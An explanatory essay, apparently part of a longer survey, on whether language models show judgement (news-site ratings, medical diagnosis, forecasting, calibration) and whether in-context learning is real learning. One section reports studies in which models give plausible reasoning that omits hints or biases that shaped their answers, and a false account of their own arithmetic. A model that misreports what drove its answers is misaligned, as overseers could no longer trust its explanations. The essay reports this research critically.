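The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith set an even stricter standard for judgement in his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, quotes his definition of judgement as "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". He contrasted it with reckoning, the kind of calculation that computers excel at. For Smith, a system with judgement has to be able to tell appearance from reality, and the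 difference has to matter to it. He thought nothing matters to computers. Mitchell agrees, and counts conversing fluently and winning gold medals in mathematics competitions as reckoning.

A system could weigh the right symptoms, reach the correct diagnosis and still lack judgement in Smith's sense, because it has no stake in whether the patient recovers. A test score could not show otherwise, for much the same reason that it could not refute Searle's argument that a system can give correct answers without understanding them.

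One objection is that people often fail this standard too. Smith described judgement as something human thinking should aspire to. A tired doctor who works through a checklist without thinking about the patient may only be reckoning. If that is common, knowing that machines lack judgement doesn't tell a hospital whether to rely on the doctor or the machine. The hospital would have to compare how often each makes mistakes and how much harm they do. Smith also gave no test for which tasks need judgement and which need only reckoning, and opinions about this have changed before. People once admired great mental calculators as geniuses, but came to think of calculation as mindless after machines took it over.

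Smith's ideal may still matter in practice, because someone who cares whether a verdict is true has a motive to reopen it when a detail doesn't fit. Whether a system can learn to do this without caring is an empirical question that falls under the standard about reasons.

### Rating news sites

Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, gave six models the homepages of 2,286 English-language news sites and asked whether each site was reliable. The models were Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3. All six date from 2024 or early 2025, and several were small, cheap models even then. The prompt didn't define reliability. The team compared the answers with ratings from NewsGuard, which assesses news sites against explicit standards and had rated 1,188 of these sites reliable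 and 1,098 unreliable.

The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable sites. They did worse on the reliable sites. GPT-4o mini called 32% of them unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. The team suggests that a homepage may not show everything NewsGuard considers, such as who owns the site and how it handles corrections. On 916 sites that a second organisation, Media Bias/Fact Check, had also rated, the models were often more than 90% accurate for those with high or low credibility. But GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick called about three-quarters of the medium-credibility sites unreliable.

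Among sites that NewsGuard considered reliable, the models also wrongly rejected right-leaning ones more often than others. Loru and colleagues think this reflects the training data, in which some of the vocabulary of right-leaning journalism also appears on conspiracy sites. These errors are the study's best evidence that the models relied on shallow patterns, because a model that judged sites by their vocabulary would make them.

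The team then gave the models only a site's web address. They measured the results with the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged sites that belong in the category) with recall $R$ (the share of sites in the category that the model flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Gemini scored 0.78 from the address alone and 0.86 with the page. GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 and 0.79. For comparison, a program that called every site unreliable would have a precision of 0.48 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 score of 0.65 at finding unreliable sites.

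A model that rates a site without reading it may still be exercising judgement, because an outlet's reputation is a relevant reason to trust or distrust it. Few readers need to open the BBC's homepage to decide whether to trust the BBC, and professional fact-checkers often leave a site to see what others have written about it. A model trained on much of the web may have absorbed such opinions. It may also have absorbed published ratings of the sites, in which case its answers would be more like reciting a memorised list. The scores are consistent with both explanations. A better test would use newly founded sites, or put one outlet's articles under another's address and check whether the rating followed the articles or the address.

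Loru and colleagues also compared 50 non-experts with a group of agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both groups had to choose and rank five of six criteria, look at a site's homepage and up to two articles, and give a verdict. The comparison covered only 27 Italian-language sites, because some others blocked the agents' requests.

The agents identified all the unreliable sites but also labelled many reliable ones unreliable. The people's verdicts had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's. The agents rated as unreliable 77% of the sites that people considered reliable. Both groups ranked factual accuracy first. After that, the agents favoured transparency about ownership, which people often put last, while people gave more weight to professional writing and manipulative language.

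The model matched experts more closely than these people did, and its criteria also look more like a fact-checker's. The paper nevertheless attributes the people's emphasis on accuracy to deliberation about content and the model's to word associations, although both made the same choice from the same list. That difference may be real, but this experiment did not measure it.

### Do written reasons show what decided the answer?

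Loru and colleagues based their account of the models' reasoning largely on keywords. Each model had to list words that justified its rating, decisive words from the page, and words that summarised the page. For reliable sites, the justifications included terms about neutrality and transparency. For unreliable ones, they included "misinformation" and "conspiracy", and the supposedly decisive words included "trump", "biden" and "deep state".

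The paper calls this indirect evidence, and it is weak. The prompt required the rating before the keywords, and a model's later tokens cannot affect its earlier ones, so listing the keywords cannot have influenced the rating. At best, the keywords describe a process that had already finished. A list of keywords would also look like word association however the rating was reached. An expert who had carefully investigated a site's ownership might list "transparency" too. To find out whether "deep state" decided a rating, researchers would have to remove the phrase from the page and run the model again.

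Language models' explanations often leave out factors that influenced their answers. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions after a series of worked examples. In one version, they reordered the options so that the right answer in every example was (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of 13 tasks. They almost never mentioned the pattern in their written reasoning, and instead gave plausible arguments for the wrong answer.

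Models that write long reasoning before they answer are somewhat better at reporting what influenced their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain option. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Both models are from early 2025, so rates for newer models may differ.

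A model's written steps can omit something that influenced its answer, even when the model needs those steps to reach the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku also produced a plausible but false explanation of how it had added two numbers.

These findings show that researchers can't determine the models' reasons from their explanations, whether or not those explanations are flattering. The models may still have had good reasons. This undermines both a company's claim that its model's reasoning proves sound judgement and the inference that a model is merely associating words because its explanation cites keywords.

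### "Epistemia" and the walk on a graph

Loru's team coined the word "epistemia" for the illusion of knowledge that arises when plausible text replaces verification. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) developed the idea into a general argument against machine judgement. They divide human judgement into seven stages and argue that models lack what matters at each. In their account, people perceive and parse situations, draw on experience, have goals, reason about causes, monitor their own uncertainty and care about values, whereas models only cut text into tokens and calculate which are likely to come next.

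The argument rests on Quattrociocchi and colleagues' description of text generation as a random walk through a graph. Each token is a node, and the connections between nodes carry probabilities. Nothing in the walk favours truth, so true and false sentences are both just routes through the graph.

On a graph of this kind, the next step depends only on the current node. "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet" both end at "cabinet", so the walk would have to give "is" the same probability after both phrases, and likewise for "are". Language models don't do this. In the paper's own formula, $P(\cdot \mid c_t)$, the next token depends on the entire context, $c_t$, not only on the last token.

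The picture could still work if every possible context were a node. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context of 100,000, the graph would have around $10^{470{,}000}$ nodes. No model can store a probability for each connection, so it has to compute them, and the picture doesn't describe how it does so. The computation might involve shallow associations, or something like the board state that researchers found in Othello-GPT. A person who types one word after another also traces a path through this graph, and nobody concludes from this that the person has no beliefs. The argument therefore commits the redescription fallacy.

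Quattrociocchi and colleagues also claim that models work with regularities in text and have no representations of the world. The experiments in which researchers changed a model's representation of a disc, or replaced a representation of Texas with one of California, count against the general claim, though they don't show that models represent everything good judgement requires.

The claim that models lack metacognition, meaning any ability to monitor their own uncertainty, is easier to test. Researchers can check whether a model says "I don't know" when it really doesn't know. Proponents of the claim argue that "I'm not sure" is just another likely phrase, and that a model can never withhold judgement because it must always produce an output. But the output only has to be a token, so a model can produce the tokens of "I don't know".

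One way to test a model's judgement is to measure its calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they consider 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. The researchers also had models propose answers and estimate the probability that each was correct, and these estimates were informative. With further training, models could predict whether they would know the answer to a question before trying to answer it, although they were less well calibrated on unfamiliar kinds of task.

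Post-training can damage calibration. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the average gap between confidence and accuracy on a set of exam questions as 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 after post-training. A chatbot that sounds overconfident may have been better calibrated before post-training.

Lindsey and colleagues examined the internals of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that it tends by default to decline questions about people, and that features for familiar names suppress this tendency. When those features are active for a name Haiku has little information about, it can make up an answer. This mechanism is a crude monitor that sometimes fails, but it is evidence against the claim by Quattrociocchi and colleagues that models have none.

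Part of their thesis holds despite these objections. Someone who accepts a fluent answer has skipped the work of evaluating it, whatever went on inside the model. Quattrociocchi and colleagues stress that epistemia does not depend on error rates and would persist even if models were accurate and well calibrated. Their claim is therefore about what happens to people who stop checking, and it can be true even if models judge well.

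### Gathering evidence for a diagnosis

In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, Quattrociocchi imagines a doctor who has never encountered a body and has only read millions of patient reports. He expects us to lose confidence in this doctor once we find that out. Microsoft has run a real experiment similar to this thought experiment.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turns 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into an interactive test. The doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model called the gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals a finding only in reply to a specific request. If a requested test isn't in the file, the gatekeeper invents a result that fits the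 case, because answering "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant. Doctors reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies and flagged eight as possible problems, none of which gave away the diagnosis.

Another model grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct because the treatment would be much the same. Its grades agreed well with doctors' grades. In four of the five disagreements, the doctors thought the model's grade was too strict.

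Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five roles. One role keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest illnesses, and another picks tests that would distinguish between them. A third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The remaining two watch costs and check for consistency. The 2025 results were:

| Who made the diagnosis | Accuracy | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
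| Doctors with a median of 12 years' experience | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO using o3 | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, set for highest accuracy | 85.5% | $7,184 |

In October 2026, Microsoft published a newer version of the study in *Science*, which it announced in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). In this version, MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the journal cases correctly. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the doctors' score as 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), reports that, according to the study's data, much of the improvement came from better underlying models, and the five roles added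 to it.

The Chinese outlet 字母榜, in *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), describes one of the test cases, a patient who had been falling repeatedly for months and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and teeth that had loosened and fallen out. GPT-5 on its own pursued a nerve problem, ordered a series of tests and gave a vague explanation involving several factors. MAI-DxO connected the gum and tooth symptoms with the patient's gastric bypass and low fruit intake, considered scurvy and confirmed it with a vitamin C test.

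This case is better evidence about reasons than a list of keywords. The gatekeeper revealed the vitamin C level only when asked, so the system must have arrived at scurvy before it had the confirming result. It also revised its view as evidence came in, which models cannot do, according to Quattrociocchi in Scientific American. Still, this is a single case that the researchers chose as an illustration. GPT-5 failed when used on its own, which also shows that a strong model can fixate on its first idea, as doctors sometimes do.

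The models may instead have memorised the diagnoses, since the journal had published all the cases. Nori and colleagues kept the newest 56 apart during development, partly because many had appeared after the models' training data ended, but newer models may have been trained on those too. The emergency cases come from hospital records, which are less likely to be in a model's training data. A more direct test would alter the decisive facts, for example by making the vitamin C level normal, and check whether the diagnosis changed.

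The comparison with doctors has limits too. The doctors were generalists working alone on cases that would normally go to specialists or a team, and EconoTimes notes that the simulation did not show how patients would have fared. The system also received every finding in words, so someone else had already looked at the gums and decided the bleeding was worth recording. Noticing such things is part of a doctor's judgement. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which real patients will talk to the system.

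### Forecasts and research proposals

A model can't have memorised the answer to a question about the future. Forecasting contests also test calibration, because they usually score probabilities with a rule that rewards honesty. One simple rule, the Brier score, takes the squared difference between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If events of a certain kind happen with probability $q$, the expected penalty is

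$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$$

The average penalty is smallest when $p = q$. For events that happen 70% of the time, a forecaster who says 70% has an average penalty of 0.21. Saying 95% raises it to 0.27, and saying 50% raises it to 0.25. A system that continuously simulated confidence, as Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe, would score badly.

Ben Wilson (2026) compared people and AI systems on the forecasting platform Metaculus in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. On questions from May to August 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters scored 0.26 points per question higher than a team of the ten best bots, which is a statistical tie. The gap was about as small in spring 2026, but it was 20 points a year earlier. If the standard for judgement is matching experts, these systems have caught up with some of the best human judges in a field where no rule gives the answer.

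Language models have not caught up with people at judging research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety proposals for 92 pairs that experts had labelled. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so the best model was barely distinguishable from guessing. Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (2026). Two scored near chance and one scored below it.

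Feedback may explain much of the difference. Every forecasting question eventually has an answer, so developers can have a model forecast thousands of past events that happened after its training data ends, and reinforce the probabilities that score well. Diagnoses can often be confirmed too. But it may take years to find out whether a research proposal was worthwhile, and most rejected proposals are never carried out. Developers can train a model on experts' preferences instead, but the model may then learn to favor proposals that merely sound good.

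This explanation has not been tested directly, and it doesn't fit every result. No event settles whether a news site is reliable, yet the models that Loru and colleagues tested agreed with NewsGuard fairly well. The difference may be that people have written a great deal about well-known news sites and nothing about a new proposal.

The lack of outcomes also makes the low scores harder to interpret. Forecasts can be checked against events, but when a model disagrees with experts about a proposal, the experts may be wrong. Other people agreed with the experts' labels only about three times in four. But if the labels were mostly noise, people would have scored near 50% too. The experts and the other people must have been responding to something in the proposals that the models missed, whether real merit or a shared taste.

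## Do models learn from examples in the prompt or recognise tasks they already know?

Given the prompt "dog → perro, house → casa, milk →", a language model will usually answer "leche". The two word pairs don't contain the Spanish for "milk", so the model must have learned the word in training. Suppose a prompt instead contains twenty messages from two people, each labelled A or B, and asks who wrote the next one. If the messages are private, the training data doesn't show how A and B write, so a model that beats chance must have learned something from the examples.

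Learning a task from examples in the prompt and recognising a task the model already knows are both cases of in-context learning. Whether the name fits depends on what counts as learning and how often models do each.

### Three definitions of learning

In the broadest sense, learning is improvement with experience. A model that answers better after twenty examples than after none meets this definition, even if the examples only helped it recognise a task it already knew.

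Computer scientists often use a stricter definition, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. A learner sees labelled examples of an unknown rule and forms a guess, $f$, about the rule. The learning is "probably approximately correct", or PAC, if

$$\Pr[\text{error}(f) \le \epsilon] \ge 1 - \delta$$

With $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.1$, at least 90% of batches of examples must give the learner an error rate of 5% or less on new cases. The definition doesn't depend on how the learner stores what it has learned, so fixed weights don't disqualify a model. De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, therefore counts in-context learning as learning in the mathematical sense, treating the model and the examples in its prompt together as the learner. Experiments are needed to determine how well real models satisfy the inequality.

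A third definition requires a lasting change in the learner. Some psychological theories measure learning partly by retention, and others require the learner to store knowledge and retrieve it after any length of time. De Wynter sets the second group aside because in-context learning lasts only as long as the examples stay in the context. But permanence is a strict requirement. If someone with severe amnesia picks up a card game in an afternoon and forgets it by evening, most people would say that they learned the game and then forgot it.

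### Recognising a task and learning one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call the two cases task recognition and task learning. In task recognition, the model uses the examples to identify a task and then applies what it already learned in training. In task learning, it learns a new link between inputs and labels from the examples. A model can recognise a task even if the labels in the examples are wrong, but if the labels are arbitrary symbols, it has to learn what each one stands for.

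In GPT-3 and two families of open models, task recognition alone gave reasonable results, but these did not improve with larger models or more examples. Task learning appeared as the models grew and improved with more examples.

Some tasks fall between recognition and learning. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) distinguishes between choosing a familiar task, combining familiar parts and inferring an unfamiliar rule. A robot might already know how to put objects in the left or right bin, and one demonstration shows it which bin to use. Another demonstration might combine two rules the robot knows, one about colour and one about order, in a way it hasn't seen before.

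*Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that, during pretraining, the ability to recognise known tasks competes with the ability to learn from examples in the prompt, and that models do worse at in-context learning when this competition is stronger. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2025) found a related trade-off. Training data in which rare, extreme cases turn up relatively often helps a model select the right task when conditions change, but makes it worse at generalising, especially from few examples.

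### The Bayesian account

Nobody designed the first large language models to learn from examples in the prompt, so the ability needs explaining. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) starts from the fact that documents are coherent. A short biography, for instance, tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model must infer which hidden pattern, or "concept", the document follows.

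The prompt "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was" is an odd document, because biographies seldom jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". But the same inference still points to nationalities, and GPT-3's top prediction was "Polish". For a finite list of concepts, the account can be written as

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\text{concept}} p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})$$

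The model makes a prediction under each concept and weights it by how probable the concept is, given the prompt.

Suppose a prompt labels film reviews and only two tasks are possible. In the ordinary task, a good review gets the label "positive" 90% of the time and "negative" 10% of the time, which allows for mistakes. In the flipped task, the percentages are the other way round. Flipped labels are rare in the training data, so the flipped task starts with a probability of 0.01. Each good review with the label "negative" is then nine times likelier under the flipped task (0.9 against 0.1). After $n$ such examples, Bayes' rule gives

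$$P(\text{flipped}) = \frac{0.01 \times 9^n}{0.01 \times 9^n + 0.99}$$

| Examples | Probability of the flipped task | Probability of "negative" for the next good review |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

After two examples, the model's best guess for a good review is still "positive". After three it is "negative".

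Xie and colleagues proved that the predictions approach the best possible accuracy as examples accumulate, provided that the right concept differs enough from the others to outweigh the effect of an unusual prompt. The proof assumes that the right concept belongs to the family of concepts that generated the training data. Without this assumption, the right concept could start with a probability of zero, which no number of examples can raise. If each example multiplies the odds by nine, a concept that starts at one in a million reaches 83% after seven examples.

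In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) proved that models trained on a mixture of hidden tasks can pick up those tasks efficiently from a prompt. They concluded that this is more a matter of identifying the task than of learning it.

Whether Bayesian inference amounts to recognition or learning depends on the possibilities being considered. If they are two familiar tasks, it is recognition. If they are all the straight lines $y = wx + b$, the examples (1, 5) and (2, 7) rule out every line except $y = 2x + 3$, which gives 23 for $x = 10$. Training may never have included that line. A statistician who did the same would be doing regression, which most people would call learning from data.

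Transformers can learn from examples in the prompt. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) trained some from scratch on examples of linear functions. When the prompt contained examples of a linear function the models had never seen, they predicted its values about as well as least squares, the standard statistical method. The models had learned about linear functions in general during training, but had to infer the particular function from the prompt.

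Some evidence from inside models supports the Bayesian account. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) studied small transformers trained on sequences from a fixed set of random processes, and found activations that represent how probable each process is given the sequence so far. This doesn't settle how much of a chatbot's in-context learning is recognition, because nobody has a list of the tasks its training covered.

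### What happens when the labels are wrong

Researchers have tried to separate learning from recognition by changing the labels in the examples. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave 16 labelled examples of a task, such as judging the sentiment of a text, to six models, including GPT-3. They tested up to 26 datasets and two ways of extracting an answer from each model. When they replaced the labels with random ones, scores dropped by only 0 to 5 percentage points and mostly stayed well above the scores without examples.

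Other features of the examples mattered more. Replacing the texts with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most of the comparisons. When answers were extracted in the usual way, using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points. Keeping the format of an input followed by a label also mattered. The Bayesian account can explain this, because a film review with the wrong label is still a film review followed by "positive" or "negative", which is enough to rule out translation or summarising as the task.

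Min and colleagues' results suggest that models don't learn new tasks at inference time, if learning means capturing how the inputs correspond to the labels. If learning also includes adapting to the format and the kind of text, they concluded that models do learn. There were some exceptions to the average results, such as a drop of nearly 14 points for one model on a set of financial news.

Random labels are a weak signal because they don't point to any other rule. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) instead flipped all the labels, so that the examples consistently contradicted what the models knew. Small models' answers changed little. Scored against the true labels, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it was mostly following the flipped labels. Following them perfectly would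 have given a score of about 10%.

They also replaced the labels "negative" and "positive" with "foo" and "bar", and large models lost little accuracy while small ones lost a lot. Google's PaLM models had to be very large to manage the hardest tasks. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the versions with 8 and 62 billion weights scored near chance, while the one with 540 billion scored well above it.

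Instruction tuning made PaLM better at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", but worse at following flipped labels. One of the original models scored 31% on flipped labels, below chance because it followed them, whereas the instruction-tuned versions never fell below chance. In Bayesian terms, the extra training may have further lowered the prior probability that "positive" means anything but positive.

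These experiments require very little learning. A model that can already tell good reviews from bad ones only has to learn which of the two labels means "good". Doing the opposite of a familiar task arguably combines two things the model already knows, the task and how to reverse an answer.

*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) reports a better test, which used private messages between two of the paper's authors that could not have been in any training data. All but one of the open models tested beat chance at identifying who wrote each message, and the Llama 2 models improved as they saw more examples. The models may have already known what authorship tasks are like in general, but they had to learn the two writing styles from the prompt.

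Kossen and colleagues also repeated the experiment with random labels and found that the labels almost always mattered, at least when the model could do the task at all. They think Min's team missed much of the effect because it measured only whether answers were right, used just 16 examples and tested mostly small models. If a model's probability for the right label drops from 0.95 to 0.60, its accuracy doesn't change because its answer is still right, but the logarithm of the probability, which Kossen's team measured, drops from −0.05 to −0.51.

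Two of their results don't fit an ideal learner. With flipped labels, the models beat chance but remained less certain than with ordinary labels, and the gap remained when the context was full. Telling the models about the flip helped only at first. In the film review example, by contrast, four examples almost completely overcome the initial preference.

The order of the examples mattered too. When the labels switched partway through the prompt, the models leaned towards whichever rule had come last, even after equal numbers of examples of each. A Bayesian reasoner who assumed a single fixed task would ignore the order, because each example multiplies or divides the odds by some factor and the result is the same in any order. A reasoner who expected the task to change would give recent examples more weight, and conversations often do change direction.

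### Examples can bring out memorised text

When examples improve a model's score, the reason may be neither recognition nor learning. In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues write that some researchers attribute in-context learning to memorising vast amounts of data, while others think models have developed a genuine algorithm.

Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in In-Context Learning*, checked whether GPT-4 had memorised test questions. They gave it the first part of a question from a public dataset and asked for the rest. Without examples, it reproduced 11% to 16.5% of the questions exactly or nearly so, depending on the dataset. With 200 examples of other questions from the same dataset, it reproduced 24% to 75%. Leaving out the labels made little difference for most datasets.

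On three of the four datasets, GPT-4's accuracy rose with the amount it reproduced, with correlations of 0.88 to 1.00. On the fourth, the correlation was −0.30. The high correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because they cover only five prompt lengths, and adding examples could raise both measures without either causing the other.

Some of the apparent memorisation may be in-context learning. One question began "Pete envies Martin although he is very successful", and GPT-4 correctly completed it with "Pete is very successful". In this dataset, where the figure reached 75%, the second sentence often repeats part of the first with a name in place of the pronoun. A model could pick up that pattern from the examples and guess the rest. Guessing seems less likely to explain how GPT-4 completed "How many cubic feet of space does a" with "gallon of water occupy?"

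The study is a good reason to distrust gains on old public datasets, including several that Min, Wei and Kossen used. But memorisation can't explain the result on the private messages.

### Nine tasks and 1.89 million predictions

De Wynter's study (ICLR conference, 2026) uses almost no natural language. It tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE, all from 2023 or 2024, on nine artificial tasks and collected 1.89 million predictions from each model. The prompts contained between 0 and 100 examples. Some had only examples, and others also had a description of the task, a formal statement of the rule or worked reasoning.

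The study deliberately mislabelled about 5% of the examples, so a model that learned a rule perfectly would score about 95%. Guessing would score about 50% on every task except the last one below. The table gives the models' average accuracy with the best prompt for each task. Where the study also tested three conventional machine-learning methods, the table includes the accuracy of the best one.

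| What the model had to do | Language models | Conventional method |
|---|---|---|
| Find "abcabb" in a string of letters | 94% | 87% |
| Check whether a path through a network visits every point once | 89% | – |
| Check the balance in a vending machine after some purchases | 81% | 84% |
| Say whether a string of 0s and 1s has an even number of zeros | 80% | 95% |
| Check whether some moves join two parts of a path in a maze | 77% | – |
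| Check the result of adding and removing items from a stack | 73% | 72% |
| Check whether some moves lead out of a maze | 63% | – |
| Check whether one string is another string backwards | 61% | 72% |
| Calculate the balance in the vending machine | 16% | – |

Accuracy generally rose with the number of examples and usually peaked at 50 to 100, far more than the handful that people associate with in-context learning. The differences between models and between prompts also shrank as examples were added. With enough examples, models did nearly as well when random words replaced the task description as they did with the real description. This is evidence that they learned from the examples, since random words don't describe the task.

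Other results suggest that the models learned little from the examples. They found "abcabb" almost perfectly but did poorly on one of the mazes, though the same simple kind of machine can do both. They could often check a balance but seldom calculate one, and more examples hardly helped. GPT-4o did at least as well on average when every example had a negative label, so it can't have relied much on the contrast between positive and negative cases.

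The study also tested what happens when new cases differ from the examples. In one task, the strings grew to more than five times their original length. The study used five levels of difference, from 0 to 0.85 on a measure of the distance between the two data sources. Accuracy declined for every type of prompt in the main analysis, most steeply when the prompt included worked reasoning.

De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is formally a kind of learning but not a robust one, because models pick up statistical regularities in the prompt rather than the relations that define the task. De Wynter attributes this to models generating text one token at a time, since all four models behaved alike.

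The uneven results across similar tasks support the first part of this conclusion better than the decline does. By the reported slopes, accuracy falls by only about 2 percentage points on average from the smallest difference to the largest, and by about 11 for GPT-4o with worked reasoning. These averages may hide larger drops, because they include tasks on which the models were already close to guessing and could not do much worse. But the test is stricter than Valiant's definition of learning, in which the new cases come from the same source as the examples. A learner could fail on much longer strings and still meet that definition.

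The comparison with conventional methods is also uneven, because those methods could train on 2,000 examples while the language models saw at most 100. The conventional methods got worse on unfamiliar data too, except at counting zeros.

The evidence doesn't fully support the claim about generating text one token at a time, because the four models also had broadly similar training, which could equally explain why they behaved alike. The transformers in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* also produced predictions from a sequence of examples, and they still worked when the new inputs came from a different distribution. They were trained only on such problems, so what a model is trained on seems to matter too.

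### Learning new functions

*In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) found more impressive learning in Alibaba's Qwen-3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights. The researchers generated random mathematical functions with one to four inputs, gave the models up to 49 examples of each in the prompt, and asked for the output at a new point. The functions were new, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers.

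The team compared the models with two other methods. One copies the output of the nearest example, as a simple version of LOOK-UP would. The other is a statistical method that is given the family the function comes from, so its predictions are close to the best possible. The models' errors were well below those of copying and generally approached those of the statistical method as the number of examples grew. The two larger models performed about equally well, and both did better than the smallest.

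Copying is an easy baseline to beat, and a version of LOOK-UP that averaged nearby entries would often beat it too. The new points also came from the same range as the examples. The experiment is therefore good evidence against memorisation and simple repetition from the prompt, but weaker evidence that the models found a rule that would hold outside that range.

This may be why the two studies reach such different conclusions. With a fairly smooth function, a nearby example has a similar answer. When the task is to say whether a string has an even number of zeros, changing a single digit reverses the answer, so the most similar examples are the most misleading. A model that generalises by similarity would do well on Akata's functions, fairly well at telling two people's messages apart, and badly on the zeros task. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and it doesn't account for the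 models' 80% score on the zeros task.

### What newer models would change

Most of these results come from models that answered in a single step or with short written reasoning. A model that reasons at length can propose a rule, check it against each example in the prompt and try another if the rule fails. De Wynter left such models out and expects them to do better but still struggle with complex tasks, unfamiliar data and consistency across similar tasks. Longer context windows also fit more examples, which matters if Kossen's models stopped improving on flipped labels partly because they ran out of space.

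Higher scores would not necessarily mean more learning. Counting zeros and checking paths through networks are standard exercises in computer science, so a newer model may recognise them from a few examples, however strange the symbols are. As models come to know more tasks, it becomes harder to find one they would have to learn. To test for learning, researchers would need rules generated after the model's training ended, with no description in the prompt and with test cases outside the range of the examples.

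They would also need to check how much of the rule the model had learned from the examples. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) examines which parts of a predefined concept a model recovers from its examples, as well as whether its output is right.

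## How does a model with fixed weights adapt to its prompt?

Examples in a prompt change a model's activations but not its weights. The weights can still hold a general procedure that the model applies to the contents of the prompt, much as a calculator's circuits can add two numbers that nobody has added before. Researchers have proposed several such procedures, and the evidence that real language models use them is much stronger for some than for others.

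### Copying what came next last time

Suppose a text mentions "Professor Quenby" and the word "Professor" turns up again a page later. A model will probably continue with "Quenby", although the name is invented and training can't have linked the two words. An attention head that makes this kind of prediction is called an induction head, and it relies on another head in an earlier layer. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) breaks the computation into five steps, which look like this if each word is one token:

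1. At "Quenby", the earlier head attends to the token just before it, "Professor".
2. The earlier head copies the identity of "Professor" into the running list of numbers at "Quenby".
3. At the second "Professor", the induction head makes its query from the current token. Its key for the "Quenby" position comes from the copied information, and its value comes from "Quenby" itself.
4. The query matches that key, because both encode "Professor", so the induction head attends to "Quenby".
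5. The induction head copies the value forward, which raises the probability of "Quenby".

The weights contain a way of finding what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Because this works for any pair of tokens, the model can use it on a prompt about Quenby even though the weights contain no information about Quenby.

Researchers find these heads by generating a random series of tokens and repeating it once. During the repeat, they measure how much each head attends to the token that followed the current one the first time. The series is random so that the model can't rely on memorised phrases. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) used this test and counted 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary models with 1.7 billion weights. Models with a separate built-in component for copying had only four in the rest of the network, presumably because the component made induction heads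 less necessary.

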